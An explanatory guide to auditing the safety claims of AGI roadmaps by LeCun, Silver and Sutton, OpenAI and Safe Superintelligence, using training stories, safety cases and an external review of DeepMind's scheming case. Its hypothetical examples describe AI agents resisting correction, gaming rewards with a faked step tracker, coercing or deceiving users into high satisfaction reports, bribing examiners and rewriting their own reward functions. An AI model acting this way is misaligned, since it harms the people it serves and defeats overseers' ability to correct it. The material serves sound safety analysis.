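# How to audit the safety claims in an AGI research roadmap

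## What AGI roadmaps are and what they say about safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, as people do, and not just within one task such as chess. Superintelligence is AI that goes well beyond human ability. An AGI roadmap is a public document or statement, such as a technical paper, an essay or a company's launch page, that proposes a route to either. Its main purpose is to argue that the route will work, and it usually includes a shorter passage on why the result will be safe.

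Silver and Sutton are well-known researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that AI systems should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Risks and safety benefits take up less than one of the essay's eight pages. One benefit they list is that "misaligned reward functions can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". In their example, a system is maximising paperclip production, and its reward function changes when people show concern, before the paperclips have consumed the Earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

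This sentence may well be true, but to judge it, a reader needs to know what a reward function is, what makes one misaligned, and who would notice the error and from what signs. The reader also needs to know how much harm the system could do before the error is corrected, whether it could interfere with the correction, and which cases the word "often" leaves out. Answering these questions requires some vocabulary.

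### The parts of a learning agent

In AI, an agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal. Its parts are easiest to understand through the example of a person learning to drive.

The reward function is the code that scores what an agent does during training. For the learner driver, it is the examiner's mark sheet, which sets how many points to deduct for each fault, such as missing a mirror check or hitting the kerb, and covers only the faults somebody thought to list. Some researchers use the term "cost" instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep it low.

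Marks often arrive late. A learner who pulls out to overtake just before a bend has not lost any marks yet, but after a few lessons she gets a sinking feeling when she does it. That feeling works like a value function, or critic, which is a learned estimate of the total reward the agent can expect from later steps, usually with distant rewards counted for less. An agent can use a value function to judge a plan before acting. Because the estimate is learned, it can be wrong even when the mark sheet is right.

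A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an action. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery and that driving aggressively could end in a skid.

Planning by search uses these parts to choose actions. A driver who meets roadworks might consider taking the river road, taking the motorway or waiting, predict how each would turn out, and choose the best. A planning program does the same with far more candidates. It proposes sequences of actions, predicts their outcomes with the world model, scores those outcomes, and keeps the sequence with the best score. In the design Meta AI describes, the program then carries out only the first action and plans again.

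In imitation learning, a system learns by copying examples and needs no score, much as a learner driver might copy her instructor at each junction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get much of their ability in a similar way, by training to predict text that people wrote. The difference between imitation and planning matters for safety because an imitator will tend to do what the people it copied would have done, whereas a planner searches for whatever scores best, which may be something no person has ever tried.

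### Three families of roadmap

**World-model architectures.** These roadmaps start from how quickly people learn. Meta AI notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems still fall short after millions of trials in virtual environments. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes a system that learns how the world works largely by passive observation, such as watching video, and then plans its actions to minimise a cost function. Its world model leaves out detail that nobody could predict or use. For example, a driver has to anticipate the other cars but not the movement of leaves on roadside trees. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself quite specialised. His company, AMI Labs, promises planning "subject to safety guardrails", meaning fixed limits that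 every plan must satisfy before the system carries it out. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasts them with language models, which rely on fine-tuning (extra training after the main run).

**Reinforcement learning from experience.** Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people is unlikely to take a system far past them, and that good human data is running out. Their agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. Its rewards would come from measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than an expert's opinion of its answers. They cite AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, as a sign that the shift has begun. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians, generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning,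 and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton name two safety benefits besides correctable rewards. An agent could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow any self-improvement. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

**Scaling plans that expect AI to automate AI research.** The largest companies have scaled up their language models, trained them further with reinforcement learning, and now expect such models to do much of the research that produces their successors. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. The goals in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, include building an automated AI researcher, using it for repeated rounds of alignment work, and keeping people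 in the loop. Recursive self-improvement is already partly under way. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reported the same month that, by the company's own account, AI agents do three days' work for every one that its human researchers do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, meanwhile warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, an opinion piece in favour of regulation, Piper (2026) attributes the same intention to Anthropic and expects the human role to shrink towards reading results and reviewing reports. For safety, these plans rely on automated alignment research, in which AI systems would help to work out how to align more capable ones.

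These approaches overlap. Silver and Sutton also want world models, LeCun's design contains a value function, and language-model companies use a lot of reinforcement learning. For someone checking safety claims, the useful difference is how each approach is meant to keep the system's behaviour acceptable. LeCun relies mainly on cost functions and limits that designers fix in advance, Silver and Sutton on a reward that adapts to its users, and OpenAI on research that it expects AI to help carry out.

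### Wrong aims and serious harm

An agent can go wrong by doing exactly what a flawed reward function favours. For example, if the only penalty for speeding comes from roadside cameras, a driver who cares only about avoiding penalties will brake at each camera and speed up after it. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward function in a way its designers did not intend.

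Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the marking criteria are sound. Suppose a learner driver practises only on roads where the car in front always keeps to the speed limit. "Obey the limit" and "match the car in front" earn the same marks there, so her instructor can't tell from the marks that she has learned the second. Then she joins a motorway behind somebody doing 100 miles an hour and matches their speed. She still drives skilfully, but she is pursuing the wrong goal, which looked like the intended one in training because both led to the same behaviour.

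Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means. For example, a nurse and a bank robber have different goals, but both want a working car. For an AI agent, the equivalents would be staying switched on and gaining resources, since an agent can pursue few goals after a shutdown. In the paperclip example, a sufficiently capable planner with the wrong reward function might have a reason to prevent people from correcting it, because a corrected version would make fewer paperclips, which is a worse outcome under its present goal. Whether real systems would behave like this depends on how they represent their goals and how far ahead they plan.

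These problems concern a system's aims, which people often fail to distinguish from the harm it does. A system is aligned if its aims are acceptable, and safe if it does no serious harm, whatever its aims. A bank robber in a locked cell is safe in this sense but not aligned. A kind and careful driver is aligned, but she may still kill a cyclist if she misjudges the ice.

A safety provision is anything a roadmap offers as a reason to expect a safe system, and it can work through either property. Silver and Sutton's correctable reward concerns alignment, because it is meant to bring the agent's aims closer to what people want. The slowness of physical experiments, which they also mention, could help only by giving people more time, whatever the agent's aims. AMI Labs' guardrails would limit what a system may do in pursuit of a task, so they could in principle prevent harm even when the task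 is badly specified. Evidence for one property doesn't automatically count for the other, since a restricted system may still have bad aims and a system with good aims may still cause harm.

### A billion dollars each

Until recently, readers could treat the safety passages in the first two kinds of roadmap as contributions to a debate among researchers. In March 2026, however, AMI Labs, a company less than three months old, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

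Ineffable Intelligence followed in April, raising $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Muvija M of Reuters, who described it as Europe's largest seed round, meaning a company's earliest major investment. The chipmaker Nvidia invested in both companies. Ineffable also raised public money from the British Business Bank, which put in $20 million, and the UK government's Sovereign AI Fund. About a year after Silver co-wrote the sentence on correcting rewards by trial and error, he had the funds to start building the kind of agents that sentence describes.

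### How many projects engaged with safety in 2020

For the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to find every active AGI project and count how many address safety at all. They searched an earlier survey from 2017, the field's journal and conference proceedings, the web, the company database Crunchbase and the code-hosting site GitHub, mostly between June and September 2020 and mainly in English. A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years. They found 72, with a presence in 37 countries, and sorted each by its public stance on safety. They also applied the same method to projects active in 2017.

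| Stance on AGI safety | What the researchers looked for | Projects active in 2017 | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Dedicated efforts on safety | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledges the issues, no dedicated efforts | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | Argues that the concerns are incorrect or misguided | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | Too little public information to judge | 39 | 38 |
| Total | | 70 | 72 |

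A quarter of the 2020 projects had dedicated safety efforts, and the researchers could not identify any position on safety for slightly more than half. These shares had changed little in three years. Companies did slightly better than universities, with 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects rated active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones.

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the figures strongly suggested widespread neglect of safety, but they warned that some projects may work on it without saying so in public. Their rules could also understate neglect, because a project with dedicated safety efforts counted as active even if its members also dismissed safety concerns, and regardless of how good those efforts were. Every project also had equal weight, from one person's hobby to DeepMind, and 53 of the 72 were in the two smallest size classes, roughly 15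 full-time staff or fewer. The table therefore shows how projects presented themselves in public, but not what share of AGI research, by money or staff, took safety seriously.

The field has changed a good deal since the 2020 survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) unless AGI was their stated goal, partly because there were too many to survey and partly because experts disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI. Deep learning now underlies the leading systems and the scaling plans built on them. New companies have also declared superintelligence their mission. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, lists Safe Superintelligence, Recursive Superintelligence and several others from the past two years. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government projects and suggested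 that states would act mainly as regulators, but the British state is now an investor.

Statements from prominent newer companies are also more likely to mention safety. AMI Labs uses the phrase "controllable and safe" in its opening sentence. Safe Superintelligence has the word "safe" in its name, and its founders want to advance capabilities as fast as possible, provided that safety "always remains ahead". These examples are hand-picked, so they don't provide a new percentage to compare with the earlier ones. Both companies would probably count as engaged with safety under the 2020 scheme, which gives the same credit for a single sentence as for a detailed technical plan.

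## How to turn a roadmap's safety prose into a testable argument

Fitzgerald and colleagues could count the projects that mentioned safety, but a count does not show whether a project's safety claims are justified. To judge that, an auditor has to restate the claims as an argument. The argument has a conclusion, usually that the system will do no serious harm, and premises that support it. Some premises are essential, meaning the conclusion does not follow without them.

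### What counts as hand-waving

A safety claim is hand-waved if the roadmap gives no mechanism, reason or test for a premise the claim depends on. A mechanism is an account of how the premise would come true, a reason is any evidence or argument for expecting it to, and a test is an observation that could show it to be wrong. Any one of these, even a poor one, is enough to escape the label because it gives a critic something to check.

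Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that her top-floor flat is safe in a fire because the alarm will wake her and she can leave by the back stairs. His argument depends on the stairs staying clear of smoke. If he gives her no reason to expect that, the claim is hand-waved, though the stairs may be fine. If the stairs have been bricked up, the claim is false. If he only leaves out the make of the alarm, the claim is incomplete, but she can fill that gap without changing the conclusion. "I'm fitting a fire door next month" is a promise of later work, and "I don't know how long the stairs would last" is an honest statement of ignorance. Either becomes hand-waving if he adds that she can safely move in today.

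Some claims in real roadmaps are harder to classify. Silver and Sutton's remark that physical experiments take time, which may slow self-improvement, is not hand-waved, because they name a mechanism and a critic can ask how much of the work needs physical experiments at all. Their sentence about correcting misaligned rewards by trial and error is borderline. They describe how a correction would happen (people show concern and the reward function changes), but they give no reason to expect it before serious harm. If they mean that the agent will be safe, the claim is hand-waved, because it depends on the correction coming in time. The weaker claim that correctable rewards lower the risk doesn't depend on that.

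AMI Labs' launch page uses the phrase "subject to safety guardrails", but the support for that claim may be in a longer document. An auditor should read LeCun's 2022 paper before deciding that a premise has no support.

### Training stories

Few roadmaps list their premises, so the auditor has to supply the missing ones, and it helps to know in advance which premises such an argument needs. For systems that people train rather than program by hand, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2021 that every safety plan should come with a "training story". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains the two parts of a training story. The training goal describes what the finished model should be doing internally. The training rationale explains how and why the training process would produce such a model.

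The goal has to describe the inside of the model because many different models can behave well in training, as the example of the learner driver who matched the car in front shows. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if we know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, we can't rule out any behaviour in situations unlike its training.

Their own plan is to use language models purely as predictors, for example by having one predict what human researchers would write about AI safety. The training goal is a model that only predicts, not a deceptive agent pretending to be a predictor. The rationale is that training on human text is relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents, and that tools for inspecting a model's internals may cover the remaining risk. Both parts of the rationale could turn out to be wrong, but a critic can see which claims to challenge.

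*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives four criteria for judging such plans and applies them to each proposal. One proposal is to train an agent by reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction, and then to inspect the trained agent for deception.

| Criterion | Question | Hubinger's answer for this proposal |
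|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If the model really pursued the training objective, would people like the result? | It depends on which behaviour does best in the environment. Agents might follow instructions only to gain resources, or cooperate with each other but not with people. |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that pursues that objective? | Inspection could plausibly catch a model that has learned a stand-in for the objective, but probably not one that is trying to fool the inspectors. |
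| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford the method without losing the lead? | Learning in complex environments could cost far more than training on text. |
| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do the work that people want AGI for? | It could be hard to build an environment that rewards all of that work. |

Hubinger included the last two criteria because doing nothing is also safe, in the sense that it causes no catastrophe directly, but it leaves the risk from everyone else's systems unchanged. These two criteria matter to an auditor when the claim is that a roadmap will make the world safer, not just that it will produce a harmless system. All the criteria concern training methods, so they don't help much with a claim that depends on a company's promises or its ownership.

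### The builder and the breaker

Once the premises are stated, somebody has to look for situations in which they fail. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, turned this search into a two-player game. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies it to an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, a second model predicts how people would rate the video, and the AI carries out the plan with the best predicted rating. A plan that tampers with the camera could score well while a thief leaves with the diamond. The researchers therefore want to train an extra component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

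A round goes as follows.

1. The builder proposes a method. Here it is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, in the hope that it will answer the harder ones honestly too.
2. The breaker proposes a situation in which the method might fail, such as one where the AI understands the vault in terms that people do not share.
3. The builder describes what the reporter should learn in that situation, which is to translate the AI's knowledge into human terms.
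4. The breaker describes something bad that it could learn instead, which is to give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. Both reporters answer the easy questions identically, so their training scores are the same.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's situation is implausible or inconsistent. If that succeeds, the breaker needs a new situation. If it fails, the builder needs a new method.

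In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible within human understanding but misses tricks that no human would understand.

Either player may leave details vague if they could supply them on request, as a mathematician skips a routine step in a proof. It is fair to give roadmap authors the same allowance and treat a vague sentence as only incomplete if they can make it precise when asked.

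Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in any possible situation, however unlikely. They fear that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. This standard suits their research but is too strict for most audits. Silver and Sutton wrote that misaligned rewards can "often" be corrected, and one conceivable failure does not refute that. The game is still useful because each failure exposes a premise. In the vault example, the builder assumed that practice on easy questions settles how the reporter will answer hard ones, and an auditor can then ask how likely that is.

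### Whether a plan touches the hard part

A plan can withstand many small objections without addressing the main difficulty. In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, reviewed about a dozen plans and asked whether each one addressed the hard part of the problem, found a way around it, or assumed it away.

Soares thinks the hard part is what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which a system's abilities start to carry over to many new domains while its alignment does not. He compares this to humans, whom evolution shaped to have children but who later invented birth control. He judged that Eric Drexler's proposal to divide the work among many narrow AI services bypasses the problem. John Wentworth's search for concepts that any mind would find useful addresses it directly, although Soares doubts that it will succeed.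 Another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, had suggested that with the right objective, each step of training would make a system both more capable and better aligned. Soares thought this assumed the problem would not arise, because he expects much of the capability to come from outside training, as people get much of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than their genes.

These verdicts are only as reliable as Soares's view of what is hard, and he acknowledges that some researchers may not believe in the problem he describes. An auditor can avoid that dispute by taking the hard part from the roadmap itself. If the roadmap names a central problem, it is reasonable to look for the sentence that addresses it.

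Most of Soares's opponents in the post are, in his word, "imaginary". He wrote their lines himself, warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans, and showed only a few of the dialogues to the people concerned. A plan could therefore fail his test simply because he described it inaccurately.

Under the rule of charity, an auditor restates a claim in the strongest form the roadmap's wording allows before testing it. An auditor who refutes a weaker version learns nothing about the roadmap. The auditor may supply a missing premise but not the support for it, since otherwise no claim would ever count as hand-waved.

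### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers in dangerous industries have written arguments of this kind, called safety cases, for decades. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and it has since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and the machine-learning systems in cars.

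In a common format, a safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented claim that a company could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The claim rests on three smaller ones about incident monitoring, revisions to the safety case and an emergency protocol. All three could be true and the process could still take a month, because the main claim also requires the three activities to follow one another without delay. The paper states this assumption as a separate "side-claim" so that reviewers can see and question it. Much of auditing a roadmap consists of finding such assumptions.

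A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the case might fail, and there are three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a past shutdown that took ten days. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as poor records from the test of the emergency protocol. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if sound, might not support the claim. For example, staff who follow a protocol in a calm drill might ignore it under pressure.

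An argument that depends on many parts needs each part to be very reliable. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a case with seven parts, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95). If each part were only 90% likely, confidence in the whole would be 48%. These figures assume that the parts are independent and that none has a backup. Many practitioners also distrust such numbers. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. An auditor can still apply the general lesson, without exact numbers, that a conclusion is not very plausible if it depends on seven premises that are each only plausible.

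An unanswered defeater marks a place where a case needs more evidence or argument, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explains. It does not refute the case. How serious it is depends on the rest of the case. A doubt about the ability tests could be fatal if a developer argues only that its model is unable to do harm, but it matters less if the developer also has controls that would stop a capable model. The source of a doubt also matters. The template in *Defeater Cards* (2026) has a field for it, so that readers can tell a defeater based on a recorded incident from a hypothetical one.

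### Confirmation bias and outside reviewers

People who set out to show that their own product is safe tend to find that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has raised this objection to safety cases and recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. A well-known example of the problem is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had weakened the work on its safety case.

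Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), who defend safety cases, call confirmation bias a natural concern in *Assurance 2.0* because the people involved are building a case in favour of the system. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that outside review is usually occasional and mostly happens near the end. They therefore want developers to search for defeaters throughout and to write "countercases", full arguments for the opposite conclusion.

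Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recently tried this approach in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that this model lacked at least one. The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

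The reviewers found one premise especially weak. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind said threat modelling and examples supported this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with employees. The analogy is a reason, so the premise isn't entirely unsupported, but the support is much weaker than DeepMind's description suggests.

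The reviewers also offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike case is strong, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. But Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion for financial losses.

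This is good evidence that outsiders can find gaps a developer left. It is weaker evidence for the particular method, because the reviewers judged the usefulness of their own findings and Bloomfield helped create the method. The team of six needed about four person-months for a single round, with little input from DeepMind. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

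Outside reviewers can be biased too, because people who look for holes tend to find them. The rule of charity helps, and it is especially important when the roadmap is only a few paragraphs long.

### Safe Superintelligence's promise as numbered premises

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Eight months later the company had no product ready for market, and Fortune (2025) wrote that little was known about it apart from its stated aim. An audit of its safety claims therefore has to rely mostly on its launch statement.

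Safe Superintelligence promises to work on safety and capabilities "in tandem" while "making sure" that safety stays ahead. It describes both as technical problems that call for engineering and scientific breakthroughs, and says its business model protects this work from short-term commercial pressure.

"Ahead" could mean simply that the company puts more effort into safety than into capabilities. But a company can put enormous effort into a problem and still not solve it, so on that reading nothing follows about whether its systems will be safe. The charitable reading is that before the company builds a more capable system, it will already have methods that are good enough to keep that system safe. The argument then runs as follows:

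1. The company works on safety and capabilities together, as technical problems. (Stated.)
2. Its researchers will find methods good enough for every level of capability, up to superintelligence. (Implied.)
3. Before building each system, they can tell whether their methods are good enough for it. (Unstated, essential.)
4. If the methods are not good enough, the company will hold back until they are. (Implied by "making sure", essential.)
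5. Short-term commercial pressure will not prevent it from holding back. (Stated, in support of premise 4.)

Conclusion: no system that the company builds will do serious harm.

An auditor can find the essential premises by deleting each one in turn and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Premise 1 is not essential, since a company that finished its safety work before starting on capabilities could reach the same conclusion. More surprisingly, neither is premise 2. If the researchers never find good enough methods but premises 3 and 4 hold, the company will stop without having built anything dangerous. It will have kept its promise, even though it failed in its mission of building a safe superintelligence. The company can therefore leave the breakthroughs to later work, and an auditor should not fault it for having no training story in 2024.

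Premise 5 partly supports premise 4, but commercial pressure is only one of the things that might keep a company from stopping. Wanting to reach superintelligence before a rival does could also keep it from stopping, as could the plan to go "as fast as possible".

Premise 3 has no support. The statement includes no measure of safety or capability, and no way to tell which is ahead. A breaker could describe a training run that improves a system far more than its developers expected, so they discover only afterwards that their safety methods no longer work on it. The company might reply that it will increase capability in small steps and test the system after each one. That would be a mechanism, and a critic could then ask how small the steps are and what the tests measure. Without such a mechanism, the promise to keep safety ahead is hand-waved, even if the company keeps it.

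## What the system is rewarded for, and what it learns to want

Silver and Sutton's essay gives an auditor more to test than Safe Superintelligence's launch statement does, because the essay sketches how the agent's reward function would work. They present this as one approach and say others may be possible.

### The reward proposal

Silver and Sutton object to the way companies usually reward language models, in which an expert judges a model's answer before seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. They call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it limits performance, because an agent cannot learn a strategy whose merits the expert fails to see. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure the results of the agent's actions. For example, an agent that works on global warming might be rewarded according to measured carbon dioxide levels. Human opinions can also be grounded if they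 come after the result, as when somebody reports whether a cake was tasty after eating it instead of guessing from the recipe.

An agent that maximised a single signal, such as profit or exam results, might become very capable, but users could not easily direct it towards their own goals. Silver and Sutton therefore add a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one number, the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. If she asks to learn Spanish, it might use her exam results. She also reports how satisfied she is, and these reports adjust the network so that it can "identify and correct any misalignment". Because the reports only tune the reward, a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning.

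The essay calls this a bi-level optimisation but gives no equations. One way to write it is:

- **Inner level:** the agent finds the policy π_θ that maximises the expected value of r_θ(x₁) + γr_θ(x₂) + γ²r_θ(x₃) + …
- **Outer level:** the system picks the θ that maximises U(π_θ).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The symbol θ stands for the settings of the reward network, x₁, x₂ and so on for what happens at each step, and γ for a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. U is the satisfaction the user reports when the agent follows its policy. The agent pursues its current reward, while the outer loop searches for a reward that will lead the agent to satisfy the user. In practice both levels would run at once, so the network would change while the agent was still learning.

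### A fitness coach in numbers

Suppose a user asks the agent to improve her fitness. It could coach her honestly, attach her step tracker to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise and drug her to sleep. The last two examples come from *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents of this type.

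The numbers below are invented. Each plan gets a score out of 10 for steps, resting heart rate and sleep, and higher scores are better. The last three columns show the reward under different weightings.

| Plan | Steps | Heart rate | Sleep | Reward: steps only | Reward: equal weights | Reward: heart rate and sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coach | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Faked tracker | 10 | 3 | 5 | **10.0** | 6.0 | 4.0 |
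| Coerced user | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | **9.0** | **9.0** |

Coercion beats honest coaching by 3 points on steps, 3 on heart rate and 2 on sleep, so no set of non-negative weights would make honest coaching score highest. A negative weight on steps would put honest coaching first among these three plans, but an agent could then score even higher by keeping the user in bed.

The outer loop compares the three weightings by the satisfaction the user reports after the agent acts under each. In this example, she would report 8 with the honest coach, 4 with the faked tracker (she notices that she is no fitter) and 0 with coercion. The steps-only weighting leads to the faked tracker and scores 4, while the other two lead to coercion and score 0. The loop therefore selects steps only. None of the weightings scores 8, because none makes honest coaching the agent's best plan.

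Part of the problem is that the user never wanted a step count. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. An obvious fix is to include the user's satisfaction in the reward. The essay allows for this in a footnote, which suggests treating human feedback as the agent's overall objective. In the next table, the reward is half satisfaction and half the average of the three readings.

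| Plan | User knows the facts and speaks freely | Tracker fools the user, who reports 9 | Agent forces the coerced user to report 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coach | **7.2** | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Faked tracker | 5.0 | **7.5** | 5.0 |
| Coerced user | 4.5 | 4.5 | **9.5** |

The repair works as long as the user knows what is going on and can say what she thinks. It fails once the agent can deceive or threaten her. Basing the reward entirely on satisfaction doesn't help, because the honest coach then gets 8, the undiscovered fake 9 and the forced report 10. The outer loop would not detect the problem, because it looks for high reported satisfaction and a forced 10 is the highest possible report.

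### Byrnes's objection, premise by premise

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning. He disputes that their reward would make it safe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent plans well enough to find strategies that its designers did not foresee.
2. What it wants comes from its reward, and it has no habits copied from people to restrain it.
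3. Every reward function the network could produce scores some harmful strategy above the intended behaviour.
4. The agent will find and prefer such a strategy once it is able to carry it out.
5. By then, people will not be able to correct it in time.

Conclusion: a capable agent built this way will cooperate only while cooperation pays, and will do serious harm when it doesn't.

Silver and Sutton can hardly reject premise 1, because they want the agent to discover strategies that people have missed. Premise 5 concerns fixing faults as they appear, which is a separate kind of safety claim with its own evidence.

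The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Byrnes supports with examples. In one, an agent with five years to teach somebody Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, then use it to hire tutors or bribe whoever runs the exam. Byrnes also quotes a podcast in which Silver returned to the paperclip example, this time with a system that aims to support human well-being and responds to people's signs of distress and happiness. Silver added that he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that if signs of happiness raise the reward, an agent can raise it by forcing people to show more of them, or by altering people so that they do.

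If premise 3 is true, the outer loop cannot help. Byrnes imagines the loop as two buttons marked "good" and "bad", which tune a reward function with 100 adjustable settings. He admits that he is guessing at the meaning of a vague passage, but his point does not depend on the details. He argues that if every combination of settings leads to dangerous behaviour, no way of choosing among them will make the agent safe.

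The logic is sound, but the examples can't establish a premise this strong. They show that particular rewards fail, and Byrnes challenges readers to propose a better one that he can't break. Nobody can test every setting of a neural network this way. Byrnes also thinks a good reward function probably exists, because he believes the human brain runs on reinforcement learning and many people are sincerely kind. In the fitness example, premise 3 is false while the user is informed and free, but becomes true when the agent can fool or force her. So the same reward function might be safe for a weak agent but dangerous for a strong one, and a trial with the weak agent would not reveal the danger.

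### How an agent can learn the wrong goal from the right reward

A reward function that scored every outcome correctly would still leave the risk of goal misgeneralisation. An agent that chooses between plans with its value function wants, in effect, whatever that function scores highly. A common rule for learning the function is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate for a situation s, r is the reward received, and s′ is the next situation. The part in square brackets measures how wrong the estimate was, and α sets how far to move the estimate. Suppose the estimate was 5, the agent receives a reward of 1, the next situation has an estimate of 6, and γ is 0.9. The reward and the discounted next estimate add up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so with α at 0.1 the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14.

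Many such steps bring the value function close to the truth in situations that the agent keeps meeting. The goal can go wrong elsewhere, as follows:

1. The agent considers a new plan. Nothing has happened yet, so the reward function has nothing to score, and the value function has to judge the plan from predictions.
2. Different value functions can fit the same history, as with the learner driver who matched the car in front. If the user's fitness and her tracker reading always rose together, the agent may have learned to want either.
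3. The agent searches for the plan with the highest estimate. The wider it searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that the value function overrates, such as the paint shaker.
4. The agent carries out the plan. The reward function, which we are assuming is correct, gives a low score, and the estimate falls.

Silver and Sutton's agent would also have a world model that predicts rewards, but that model learns from the same history and can make the same mistake.

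Because of the last step, an agent that never stops learning will correct most such errors by itself. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes complains that language-model researchers often miss this because they are used to systems that stop learning once deployed. He names two exceptions. One is an irreversible action, such as the agent editing its own reward function or building a successor, which later learning can't undo. The other is something the agent deliberately never tries, so its error about that thing is never corrected.

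His example of the second is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would score the drug highly, but she has never taken it, and her value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, so she stays away. People already addicted to alcohol or opioids sometimes go further and take medicines that make the drug less rewarding, which Byrnes compares to an agent rewriting its own reward function. This is good for the person, but the same behaviour in an agent would alarm a programmer relying on the reward function to shape its goals.

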